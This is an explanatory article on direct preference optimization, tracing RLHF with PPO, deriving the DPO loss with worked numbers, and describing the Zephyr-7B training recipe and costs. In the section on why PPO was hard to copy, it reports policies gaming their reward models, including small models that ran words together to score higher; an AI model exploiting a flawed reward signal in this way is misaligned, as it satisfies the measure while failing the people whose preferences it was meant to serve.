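# Direct Preference Optimization and Zephyr: Training Open Chat Models Without Reinforcement Learning

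## How chat models were trained in 2023 and what open teams lacked

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in May 2023, in *Direct Preference Optimization*, as a substitute for the reinforcement learning that OpenAI and Anthropic used in the final stage of training their chat assistants. That October, the AI company Hugging Face released Zephyr-7B, a small chat model it had trained with DPO, and the method then spread quickly. The models of 2023 are now several generations old, but Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still teach the pipeline that DPO was meant to shorten as the standard framework for fitting a language model to human preferences.

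A language model starts as a text predictor. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every possible next token a probability. Pretraining on a huge body of text teaches it a great deal about the world, but a model that only predicts web pages may follow a question with another question instead of an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI trained pretrained models to follow instructions, producing a family of models called InstructGPT. The método, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages.

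### One Reddit post through three stages

OpenAI had earlier tried the procedure on a narrower task, summarising Reddit posts. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced that work openly and printed the one- or two-line summaries their one-billion-parameter model wrote of the same post at each stage of training. The post is by a 22-year-old who has been with a girlfriend for five years, has developed feelings for a friend, has told the girlfriend, and wants the feelings to stop. After pretraining alone, the model repeats the post's title and then tells the reader over and over that they are not in a relationship.

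Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. People write example answers, and training raises the probability the model assigns to them. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote the answers, and the SFT dataset had about 13,000 prompts.

The probability of a whole answer is a product of many small numbers, so programmers work with its logarithm, the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum. A log-probability is zero for certain text and becomes more negative as the text becomes less likely. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) gives an example in which the old OpenAI model GPT-2 receives the word "usually" and assigns log-probabilities of −3.32, −5.00 and −3.87 to the next three tokens of "usually, he would". They add up to −12.19, or about one chance in 200,000. SFT raises such sums for the example answers. Given the Reddit post, the model trained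 this way writes a tidy sentence about having feelings for a friend, which stops where it should but leaves out the girlfriend.

The next step is to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a single score. Developers use one because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu and colleagues point out. Labellers say which of several answers to a prompt they prefer, and each comparison yields a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time across 33,000 prompts. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the labels are quite noisy.

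The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, links scores to choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that a person picks the higher-scoring one. Adding ten to every score doesn't change this probability, because it depends only on the difference.

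To train the reward model, one takes pairs with known outcomes and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. This loss is small when the model already scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one, and large when it has them the wrong way round. On the Reddit post, the larger reward model that Huang and colleagues used for scoring gives the SFT summary −3.42 and a human-written summary −1.66. By the formula, a person should prefer the human one about 85% of the time. If a labeller did so, the loss on that pair would be 0.16. If the labeller took the SFT summary instead, it would be 1.92, and training would push the two scores towards each other.

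In the last stage the chat model practises against the reward model. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), and in its vocabulary the model in training is the policy, a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO shifts the policy towards answers that score well. Left to itself this goes wrong, because the reward model has seen only a small sample of possible answers and its scores mean little elsewhere. So a second term in the objective charges the policy for wandering:

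$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The goal is to find the policy $\pi$ whose answers have the highest average score after subtracting a penalty for drifting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL term is the average difference between the two models' log-probabilities for answers that the policy generates, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty.

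Hugging Face's three-token example shows how large the penalty is. Suppose one update moves the tokens' log-probabilities to −3.65, −5.04 and −3.23. The differences from their previous values sum to 0.26. OpenAI's 2019 code started with $\beta$ at 0.15, and multiplying the sum by this value gives a penalty of about 0.04, which lowers a reward-model score of 0.40 to 0.36.

After PPO, the summary of the Reddit post mentions the five years, the girlfriend and the new feelings. It scores 2.87, more than six points above the SFT version and well above the human one. It reads as a fuller summary than the SFT sentence, but the high score is weak evidence by itself because the policy was trained to raise its score from the same reward model.

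OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. SFT alone accounted for part of the gain, and PPO added more. This result largely explains why other teams wanted the third stage, PPO.

### Fresh answers and stored answers

PPO trains the policy on answers the policy has just written, which are called on-policy data. Preference pairs collected beforehand, perhaps from a different model, are called offline data. DPO in its original form uses only offline data, since it replaces the reward model and PPO with one loss on stored pairs.

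Within a single run, PPO's fresh samples seem to add no new information, as ICLR Blogposts' *RLHF without RL* argues. The model produces them, the reward model scores them based on old preferences, and no human gives new feedback. But Ouyang and colleagues also describe a longer loop, in which labellers compare answers from the current best policy and the team uses those comparisons to train a new reward model and then a new policy. Most of their own comparisons came from SFT models, with some from PPO models. Anthropic went further and refreshed its human feedback roughly weekly. This loop collects human judgments of the latest model's answers, which a fixed file of old pairs doesn't contain.

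In *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course, Lambert says that DPO optimises towards the solution implied by the stored preference pairs and the chosen $\beta$, while online reinforcement learning proceeds in steps, each using a freshly sampled batch.

### Why PPO was hard to copy

None of the formulas above was a secret. The trouble began when a team tried to run them.

The most obvious obstacle was memory. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists four models that the standard setup needs at once: the policy, the frozen reference model, the reward model and a value function. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also counts four. Four seven-billion-parameter models, stored at two bytes per parameter, take up 56 gigabytes, not counting the memory the optimizer needs. Huang and colleagues had machines with eight H100s, Nvidia's top data-centre chips at the time, and at 6.9 billion parameters they still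 had to move two of the four models into ordinary computer memory. Some open code avoided storing a fourth full model by having the value function share most of the policy's network, but many industrial recipes did not do this.

Sampling also slows PPO, because the policy has to write its answers token by token before it can learn from them, whereas SFT trains on finished text. Huang and colleagues fitted their reward model on about 93,000 pairs and then ran PPO for a million sampled summaries. When Hugging Face tried OpenAI's 2019 summarisation code in 2023, GPU utilisation was around 30% and one run took almost four days. Amazon charged $31 an hour for the only suitable machine, which comes to nearly $3,000 for the run. It did not reproduce the behaviour that OpenAI had reported.

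The reward model scores an answer only once, at the end, so PPO needs a way to estimate which of the fifty or five hundred tokens contributed to the score. It uses a value function, which predicts the final score after each token. If the result is better than predicted, PPO raises the probability of the tokens responsible, clipping the update so that no token's probability changes very far at once. When the predictions are bad, the training signal is mostly noise. Rafailov and colleagues name this as a source of PPO's instability, since the value function is itself hard to train. OpenAI had a related problem with its 175-billion-parameter reward models, which could be unstable in training. This made them poor starting points for a value function, and OpenAI used six-billion-parameter reward models throughout.

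Open teams also lacked the training settings. Huang and colleagues list more than 20 implementation details that matter for a faithful reproduction. For example, their reward model learns to score an answer only at the token that marks the end of the text, so a summary that never ends has no meaningful score. They had to infer from the behaviour of OpenAI's released model that such summaries should get a fixed score of −1. Hugging Face found another detail, which a methods section would not mention, in the optimizer, the routine that applies each update. Two standard software libraries treat one tiny constant in it differently. With the same value in both, the policy's measured drift early in training was about six times larger in one library than in the other.

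Worse, the training curves could look fine even when the model's output didn't improve to match. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) reported in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* that the loss settled and the reward rose, but human and GPT-4 judges saw no matching improvement. The policy had found patterns that the reward model overrated. Two of Huang and colleagues' smallest models scored higher on the full objective, including the penalty, by running all their words together without spaces. A GPT-3.5 judge preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time.

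### What was public, and what was missing

Rafailov and colleagues saw the limits of open RLHF when they needed a PPO model to compare with DPO on dialogue. They took one from the examples of trlX, an open RLHF library from the research group CarperAI. It had already been trained on Anthropic's public set of 170,000 dialogues with preference labels. The researchers tried various prompts and sampling temperatures (which control how random the output is) but found no combination at which it beat Pythia-2.8B, an open base model with no preference training. The PPO model's file name gives its size as 6B, so the model it failed to beat was apparently about half its size.

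The trlX episode shows that a team could download a well-known PPO model in the spring of 2023 and get something worse than a model without RLHF. It doesn't show that PPO fails for open teams, because it involved only one model and the people testing it had a rival method to promote. *Baichuan 2* (2023), which introduced a Chinese family of models with downloadable weights, used PPO with all four networks and published its main settings. Huang and colleagues' own 6.9-billion-parameter model had a win rate of nearly 80% against human summaries, again with GPT-3.5 as judge, but that was in March 2024, four years after the OpenAI work they were reproducing.

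A fair amount about RLHF was public in early 2023. Anyone could read the InstructGPT paper and download Anthropic's preference pairs, and Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF* walked readers through a summarisation project in trlX. The newest recipes were not public. OpenAI confirmed in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had used RLHF, but it declined to describe the training method or the data, citing competition and safety. Open teams also lacked preference data broad enough for a general assistant. Lambert's *RLHF progress*, a late-2023 post in the Interconnects newsletter, puts the cost of such data in the millions of dollars.

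Most teams therefore stopped after the first stage. Lambert recalls that when the DPO paper came out, most open models described as "aligned" had only had SFT. Zheng and colleagues wrote in July 2023 that the release of Meta's LLaMA models had quickly brought many developers to the SFT stage, but that the cost of trial and error kept them from going on to RLHF.

DPO gave these teams an alternative to PPO, though it is unclear how far it closed the gap with the large laboratories. It aims at the same objective as RLHF and learns from the same kind of preference pairs, so if PPO was mostly an engineering obstacle, a small team could now get what the laboratories had for little more than the cost of another SFT run. Alternatively, DPO may only have made a cheaper approximation widely available, which involved a single pass over stored answers, often with labels from somebody else's model, while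 the laboratories kept sampling, relabelling and retraining. Lambert's post offers some support for each view. He was delighted with how well DPO worked, but he had not yet heard of any commercial model trained with it.

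## The 2023 DPO paper: one loss in place of a reward model and PPO

DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor PPO because the RLHF objective has an exact solution. PPO approaches that solution through many rounds of sampling and scoring. Rafailov and colleagues instead used the formula for the solution to turn the reward-model loss into a loss on the chat model itself. A prompt with three possible answers is enough to illustrate the four steps of the argument.

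### The best policy under the penalty

The last stage of RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward after subtracting the KL penalty, which $\beta$ scales.

The reference model gives the three answers, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. A policy that copies the reference model gets an average reward of 0.5 and has no penalty. A policy that always answers A gets a reward of 1, but its penalty is log(1/0.5), or 0.69 (using natural logarithms), which leaves 0.31. Always giving the best answer is therefore worse than not training at all, and the optimum lies between these two policies.

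To find it, write the KL term as an average over the policy's own answers, divide everything by $\beta$ and flip the sign. The problem becomes

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{w(y)}\right], \qquad w(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The denominator, $w(y)$, is the reference model's probability for an answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. If these weights summed to one over all answers, they would form a probability distribution, and the whole expression would be the KL divergence between the policy and that distribution. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy would give each answer a probability equal to its weight.

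They don't add up to one, but dividing each weight by their total fixes that. The total is

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} w(y)$$

It depends on the prompt and the rewards but not on the policy, so it has no effect on which policy is best. That gives the solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the example, A's weight is 0.5 × 2.72 = 1.36. B and C have zero reward, so they keep their weights of 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing each weight by the total, 1.86, gives probabilities of about 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11. This policy's reward is 0.73 and its penalty is 0.11, for a net of 0.62, which is higher than both 0.5 and 0.31. B is still one and a half times as likely as C because their rewards are equal. With $\beta$ at 0.1, A would get more than 99.9% of the probability, and with $\beta$ at 10, only about 52%.

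None of this was new in 2023, and Rafailov and colleagues credit earlier work for the formula. The formula was hard to use because it contains $Z(x)$, a sum over every answer the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{235}$ answers that are exactly fifty tokens long.

### From the policy back to the reward

The second step turns the formula round. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

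$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Delta^{*}(y) + \beta\log Z(x), \qquad \Delta^{*}(y) = \log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The log-ratio $\Delta^{*}(y)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability from the reference model to the best policy.

The three answers again serve as a check. The log ratio is log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 for A and −0.62 for both B and C. Adding log *Z*, which is 0.62, to each gives the original rewards of 1, 0 and 0.

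So far the impossible sum is still there. It drops out in the third step, which puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, and two answers to the same prompt share the same $\beta\log Z(x)$. Subtracting one from the other removes it:

$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta^{*}(y_c) - \beta\,\Delta^{*}(y_r)\big)$$

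For A against B, the difference is 0.38 − (−0.62) = 1, so a person should pick A about 73% of the time. (The best policy also answers A 73% of the time, but this is a coincidence of the chosen numbers.) The calculation needs four probabilities, and a language model can compute each in one pass over the answer.

Nobody has the optimal policy $\pi^{*}$ at the start, of course. The last step puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in its place and adjusts that model until the labellers' recorded choices become as probable as possible. This is how developers fit an ordinary reward model too, and the loss has the same shape:

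$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y_c) - \beta\,\Delta_\theta(y_r)\big)\Big]$$

The DPO loss replaces the separate reward model's score with $\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y)$, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability of the answer. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward, hence their paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. Training still fits a reward model to the pairs, as in RLHF, but the reward model and the chat model are the same network.

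Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards of this form are as expressive as ordinary ones, provided the reference model gives every answer some probability. If two reward functions differ only by an amount that is the same for every answer to a prompt, they predict the same choices and have the same best policy. Each family of such functions contains exactly one that has the form of an implicit reward. In the example, that function gives rewards of 0.38, −0.62 and −0.62, which are the original 1, 0 and 0 with 0.62 subtracted from each.

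The same substitution works for rankings of several answers, but Lambert notes in the *Direct Alignment Algorithms* chapter of his RLHF book that people use that version far less.

### One training pair

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and some way into training the two models give a pair of stored answers these log-probabilities:

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −40 | −38 |
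| Policy | −38 | −44 |
| Change (log-ratio) | +2 | −6 |
| Implicit reward | 0.2 | −0.6 |

The margin between the implicit rewards is 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is 0.69, the policy now implies a 69% chance that a labeller would make the recorded choice, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.371. Training begins with the policy as an exact copy of the reference model, so both changes are zero, the implied chance is 50%, and the loss on every pair is 0.693.

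The table also shows the effect of $\beta$. A gap of 8 between the log-ratios means that the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one have risen almost three-thousandfold, yet at $\beta$ = 0.1 the loss has only about halved. At $\beta$ = 0.5 the same gap would give a margin of 4 and a loss of 0.018, leaving little to learn from the pair. A larger $\beta$ lets the policy fit the labels with smaller changes, so it stays closer to the reference model.

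The gradient, which is the direction and size of the update, shows what DPO does with each pair:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r)-\hat r(x,y_c)\big)\;\nabla_\theta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. The reference model is frozen, so its terms have zero derivative. Training steps against the gradient, so the second bracket raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1 that grows as the policy orders the pair more wrongly. The weight starts at 0.5 and has fallen to σ(−0.8), or 0.31, in the example. If the policy had instead moved the log-probabilities the wrong way, to −42 for the chosen answer and −36 for the rejected one, the weight would be 0.60.

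Rafailov and colleagues found that this weight matters a good deal. They also tried a simpler method, unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. When asked to summarise a Reddit post about a girl who hadn't replied to a text, the trained model wrote "girl" and then "when" over and over. A log-probability has no lower bound, so unlikelihood training can keep lowering that of a rejected answer indefinitely and ruin the model's other outputs. In DPO, the weight reduces this push as the margin grows, though at $\beta$ = 0.1 it drops below 1% only once the gap between the log-ratios reaches about 46.

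The loss depends only on how much each answer's log-probability has changed from its value under the reference model. It can therefore fall while the rejected answer remains more likely than the chosen one, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. In the example, a policy with log-probabilities of −39.5 for the chosen answer and −38.5 for the rejected one would have a lower loss than at the start. The exact RLHF solution can also leave the rejected answer more likely, because it too is a reweighting of the reference model.

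### The code and what it costs to run

Once a program has the four log-probabilities, the loss takes four lines of Python. This version follows the order of the table, with the example's numbers as comments:

```python
chosen_change   = policy_chosen - ref_chosen        # -38 + 40 =  2
rejected_change = policy_rejected - ref_rejected    # -44 + 38 = -6
margin = beta * (chosen_change - rejected_change)   # 0.1 * 8  =  0.8
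loss   = -F.logsigmoid(margin)                      # 0.371
```

`F.logsigmoid` is a standard PyTorch function, and PyTorch computes the gradient automatically. The training loop doesn't generate text, train a value function, or use a reward model that might score summaries that lack an ending.

DPO needs only two of the four models that PPO usually keeps in memory, the policy and the reference model. It can also drop the reference model during training. Because the stored answers never change, a team can compute and save the reference model's log-probabilities for them in advance, which Lambert says cuts peak memory by about half. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the weights then take up 14 gigabytes, compared with 56 for PPO, again without counting the optimizer. PPO can't compute these probabilities in advance because it needs them for answers the policy has just written.

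Rafailov and colleagues also published their settings. They used a $\beta$ of 0.1, batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate that rose to one millionth over the first 150 steps. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and this one is very small. According to Lambert, the need for such low rates partly delayed DPO's spread, since other teams took some months to find settings and data that worked.

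*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes three similar methods from the same period as DPO. SLiC-HF trains the model until the chosen answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by a fixed margin. RRHF uses ranked lists of answers but still needs a reward model to rank them, and PRO extends the idea to longer rankings by people. None of the three losses includes a reference model, so none follows from the KL-penalised objective the way DPO does. SLiC-HF came out slightly before DPO, and Lambert attributes its failure to catch on to a mixture of luck and effectiveness.

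### What the equivalence assumes

Rafailov and colleagues present DPO as optimising the same objective as RLHF. The algebra supports this, but it relies on assumptions about people, data and neural networks that hold only roughly in practice.

DPO assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial co-written by DPO co-author Stefano Ermon, traces the formula to a model in which a labeller perceives each answer's true reward plus some random noise and picks the answer with the higher total. If the noise is independent for each answer and has a standard Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve, this model gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and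 colleagues, 2024) points out. The usual reward model is built on the same formula, so this limitation is not specific to DPO.

The two methods differ when the preference data leaves some responses out. Suppose that labellers only ever compared A with B. The DPO loss then determines how much A should gain relative to B, but C appears in no pair, so a policy that answers C 90% of the time can fit the labels perfectly. A reward model trained on those pairs would have no information about C either. In RLHF, however, the penalty applies to whatever the policy writes, so it discourages drifting towards C. If the reward model scores A at 1, B at 0 and C anywhere in between, the RLHF optimum gives C a probability of between 11% and 25%.

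Song and colleagues proved a general version of this. DPO is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the reference model gives reasonable probability to every answer that any policy might favour. Online RLHF needs this condition only for policies already close to the reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues partly address this problem. In their outline of DPO, the reference model generates both answers in each pair, so the data at least match the starting point. When the pairs come from an unknown model, they first run SFT on the chosen answers and use the result as the reference model. But *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) objects that the DPO paper's analysis leaves out the distribution the answers come from, and that a dataset fixed in advance will rarely cover enough for the strongest models. Some direct evidence also suggests that the implicit reward becomes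 less reliable away from the stored pairs. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), separately trained preference models judged newly generated answers more accurately than DPO's implicit one did.

The derivation also assumes that training can set the probability of each answer independently. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so raising one answer's probability also changes the probabilities of others. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) construct an example with three answers and one parameter in which DPO lowers both the probability of the best answer and the average reward, even with unlimited clean data.

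In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) compare DPO and RLHF when the reward model or the policy is too limited. They first assume unlimited data. If both models are flexible enough, DPO and RLHF reach the same optimum. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, because it can learn the right reward and then find the best policy available. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. As an example of a large mismatch in capacity, they cite OpenAI's use of a six-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. With limited data, they find that RLHF has a further advantage when only a few of many features affect the reward, because a separate reward model can learn which ones from far fewer comparisons than DPO needs.

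So in theory DPO is more than an approximation to RLHF, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the two methods will produce the same model from a real dataset, which left much to test by experiment.

### Film reviews with a known reward

Rafailov and colleagues began with a task in which they knew the true reward, so that they could measure how well each method optimised the objective. They first fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb film reviews. The model then had to continue a review in a positive tone from its first two to eight tokens, and a separate sentiment classifier supplied the reward. The model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. The researchers used the classifier's scores to make six preference pairs from each set of four, or 150,000 pairs in all.

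They then did 22 training runs, using DPO, PPO and simpler methods at various settings. Every 100 steps they recorded the average reward and the KL distance from the reference model. They needed both numbers because a method can get more reward by moving further from the reference model. DPO had the highest reward at every KL distance.

The experiment's most informative result is that DPO also beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's true scores instead of a learned reward model's. That version had no learned reward model whose flaws could hold it back, so PPO must have optimised less well than DPO. Rafailov and colleagues tried two implementations, one off-the-shelf and one they had tuned themselves. The result shows that DPO's single loss can outdo the kind of PPO code an open team had in 2023. It is weaker evidence of what PPO could achieve at a laboratory with years of practice.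 The goal was also only to produce positive text, which is much simpler than what people want from an assistant.

### Reddit summaries

The second task was summarising Reddit posts, this time with real human preferences. All the methods started from the same SFT version of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. OpenAI had collected the preference pairs earlier, on summaries from a different but similar SFT model. GPT-4 judged each output against a human-written summary.

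DPO won 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token. DPO's performance also declined less as the temperature rose, whereas PPO's could fall to that of the original GPT-J. SFT on the chosen summaries alone brought no significant improvement, so DPO's gain did not come simply from having better examples to copy, and the model must have learned something from the contrast between the chosen and rejected summaries.

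Rafailov and colleagues say that they did not meaningfully tune $\beta$ and that the result may therefore understate DPO's performance. But they used 0.5 for this task instead of their usual 0.1.

GPT-4's judgments showed only a four-point lead, so the researchers also asked people to compare summaries. Twenty-five volunteers compared summaries from PPO at its best temperature with summaries from the other models. All were current or recent students or visitors at Stanford, and most had a background in computer science. GPT-4 judged the same comparisons using two prompts. With one, it chose the summary that better covered the important points, and with the other, it also considered concision.

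| Win rate against PPO | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| SFT | 27% | 32% | 43% |

In 272 judgments, people preferred DPO's summaries to the PPO model's 58% of the time. The margin of error would be about six points either way if the judgments were independent, but it is somewhat wider because most pairs were judged by two volunteers, who agreed with each other only 65% of the time. DPO's lead over this PPO model is probably real, but it could be small.

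Plain SFT, with no preference training, won 43% of its comparisons with PPO. The margin of error on 122 judgments is about nine points, so the volunteers did not clearly prefer PPO to the model it started from. GPT-4 judged the gap to be much wider. Beating this PPO model is a modest achievement, because people found it only slightly better than SFT, if better at all.

In the GPT-4 columns, DPO loses to PPO with the simple prompt and beats it with the concise one. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did when the prompt didn't mention length. They used the concise prompt for their main results because its verdicts were closer to the human ones. That is a sensible reason, but the 61% and 57% still depend on a choice of wording that can reverse the order of the two methods.

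Rafailov and colleagues also tested both models, without further training, on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. DPO's summaries beat the ones supplied with the articles 36% of the time at a temperature of zero and 31% at 0.25, compared with 26% and 23% for PPO. DPO did better even though PPO had also trained on extra unlabeled Reddit posts, which might have been expected to help it on unfamiliar text. Both models lost most of the time, and Rafailov and colleagues call the result only initial evidence.

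### Dialogue without a PPO model

For the third task, which came closest to a chat assistant, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's public dialogues. No suitable SFT model existed, so they made one by fine-tuning Pythia on the chosen answers and then applied DPO. In the test, GPT-4 compared the model's reply to a single question with the reply Anthropic's labellers had preferred.

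On this task, the downloaded PPO model had failed to beat untrained Pythia, so the researchers had no PPO result to compare against. They used best-of-128 instead. The SFT model writes 128 answers to each question, a reward model trained on the same preference pairs scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This takes far too much computation for everyday use, but it involves no reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether PPO was tuned properly. Going from 64 answers to 128 brought little gain.

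DPO did about as well as best-of-128 or better, while generating only one answer per question. Of the methods that took little compute to run, only DPO improved on the dataset's preferred replies. This is a good result for DPO as a way to use preference data, but it is only an indirect comparison with PPO. Rafailov and colleagues themselves call best-of-128 a "rough proxy" for PPO-level performance, and they justify the proxy partly with the summarisation results, where the PPO model was not very strong.

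The preferred replies were not always good either. For the test question "what is 7 plus 2", the preferred reply was 11. The DPO model correctly answered nine, but then explained a made-up "arithmetic-prefix method" for memorising numbers. GPT-4 judged 11 the better reply, describing it as direct and accurate. Asked how the United States came to enter the Second World War, the DPO model wrote at length about irrelevant alliances. These models were small for the time, and a higher win rate did not mean their answers could be trusted.

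The largest model in the experiments was GPT-J, with six billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for the largest InstructGPT. Only the summarisation task had a working PPO model trained on human preferences. Lambert reports that later, better-controlled studies put DPO slightly behind PPO. Every DPO run was a single pass over fixed pairs, so the paper did not test the laboratories' practice of collecting new judgments on each new model. Rafailov and colleagues raised the possibility that a DPO model might label its own answers to new prompts and learn from those, but they left it for later work. They also saw a slight decline late in the dialogue run and wondered whether it was the DPO equivalent of a policy exploiting its reward model.

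## Zephyr-7B: the recipe, its cost and what each step added

Zephyr-7B was only slightly larger than the biggest model in the DPO paper, but it was a general chat assistant, and on one popular benchmark it beat a Meta model ten times its size. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) at Hugging Face explain how they built it without paying people to write or compare answers. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had already written the dialogues for SFT, and GPT-4 had graded the answers that became preference pairs. Researchers call it distillation when a small model learns from the outputs or judgments of a stronger one, its teacher. The name Zephyr-7B usually refers to the second of the two released versions, Zephyr-7B-β, which came out in October 2023.

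### The base model and the data

The team started from Mistral 7B, an open base model from the French company Mistral AI. They considered it the best base model of its size, and on many benchmarks it matched a LLaMA model with 34 billion parameters. A good part of Zephyr's strength may therefore come from Mistral, which complicates comparisons with chat models built on weaker base models.

For SFT the team used UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million multi-turn dialogues that GPT-3.5 had generated on 30 topics. The first model, trained on all of it, capitalised words wrongly and opened its answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. About 5% of the data had capitalisation errors, which the team corrected automatically. They also removed dialogues in which the assistant disclaimed emotions or opinions that nobody had asked about. The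 final set had about 200,000 dialogues. According to Interconnects, they took a subset partly to speed up training, so many of the discarded dialogues may have been good.

The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four language models that GPT-4 scored for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The team used the answer with the highest average score as the chosen one and drew the rejected one at random from the other three. Always rejecting the worst answer would have given clearer contrasts, but the team wanted more varied pairs and a harder task.

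These data are offline, and other models wrote all the answers. In such cases, the DPO paper recommends SFT on the chosen answers, but Hugging Face's team skipped this step and fine-tuned its reference model on UltraChat alone.

### Settings and cost

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The team tried one to three epochs of each stage, and the released model was trained for one epoch of SFT and three of DPO.

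| | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Data | about 200,000 dialogues | pairs from 64,000 prompts |
| Epochs | 1 | 3 |
| Batch size | 512 | 32 |
| Peak learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| β | none | 0.1 |

Training ran on 16 Nvidia A100 data-centre chips and typically took two to four hours, or 32 to 64 chip-hours. If a chip rents for $5 an hour, a run would cost $160 to $320, compared with nearly $3,000 for Hugging Face's earlier PPO run on a summarisation task.

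The saving on data was probably larger. Lambert estimated that a broad human preference dataset costs millions of dollars, whereas Zephyr's team downloaded two public datasets, whose text and grades other groups had already generated with OpenAI's models.

### Five months and a very small learning rate

Zephyr came out five months after the DPO paper. Lambert, one of Zephyr's co-authors, attributes the delay to the search for the right data and settings. No open team could have followed this recipe in June, because the papers on Mistral 7B and UltraFeedback both date from October 2023, the same month as Zephyr's.

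The most important setting was the learning rate. In Interconnects, Lambert attributes a large part of DPO's progress that autumn to lowering it. Zephyr's peak of 5 × 10⁻⁷ confused many practitioners, who were used to a default of 3 × 10⁻⁴, 600 times higher. Adam, the optimizer used to train Zephyr, rescales the gradient so that a typical update changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate, even if the gradient is small. One update at that default could therefore move the model as far as 600 updates at Zephyr's peak rate, or almost a third of an epoch.

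The form of the loss suggests why DPO works poorly with large steps. DPO starts from an SFT model that can already hold a conversation, and its loss compares probabilities only for the stored answers. A large update can widen the margin on those pairs while making the model's writing worse in general, and the loss will not show this because DPO generates no text during training. SFT tolerates larger steps because it directly raises the probability of good text, and Zephyr's SFT stage used a learning rate 40 times higher.

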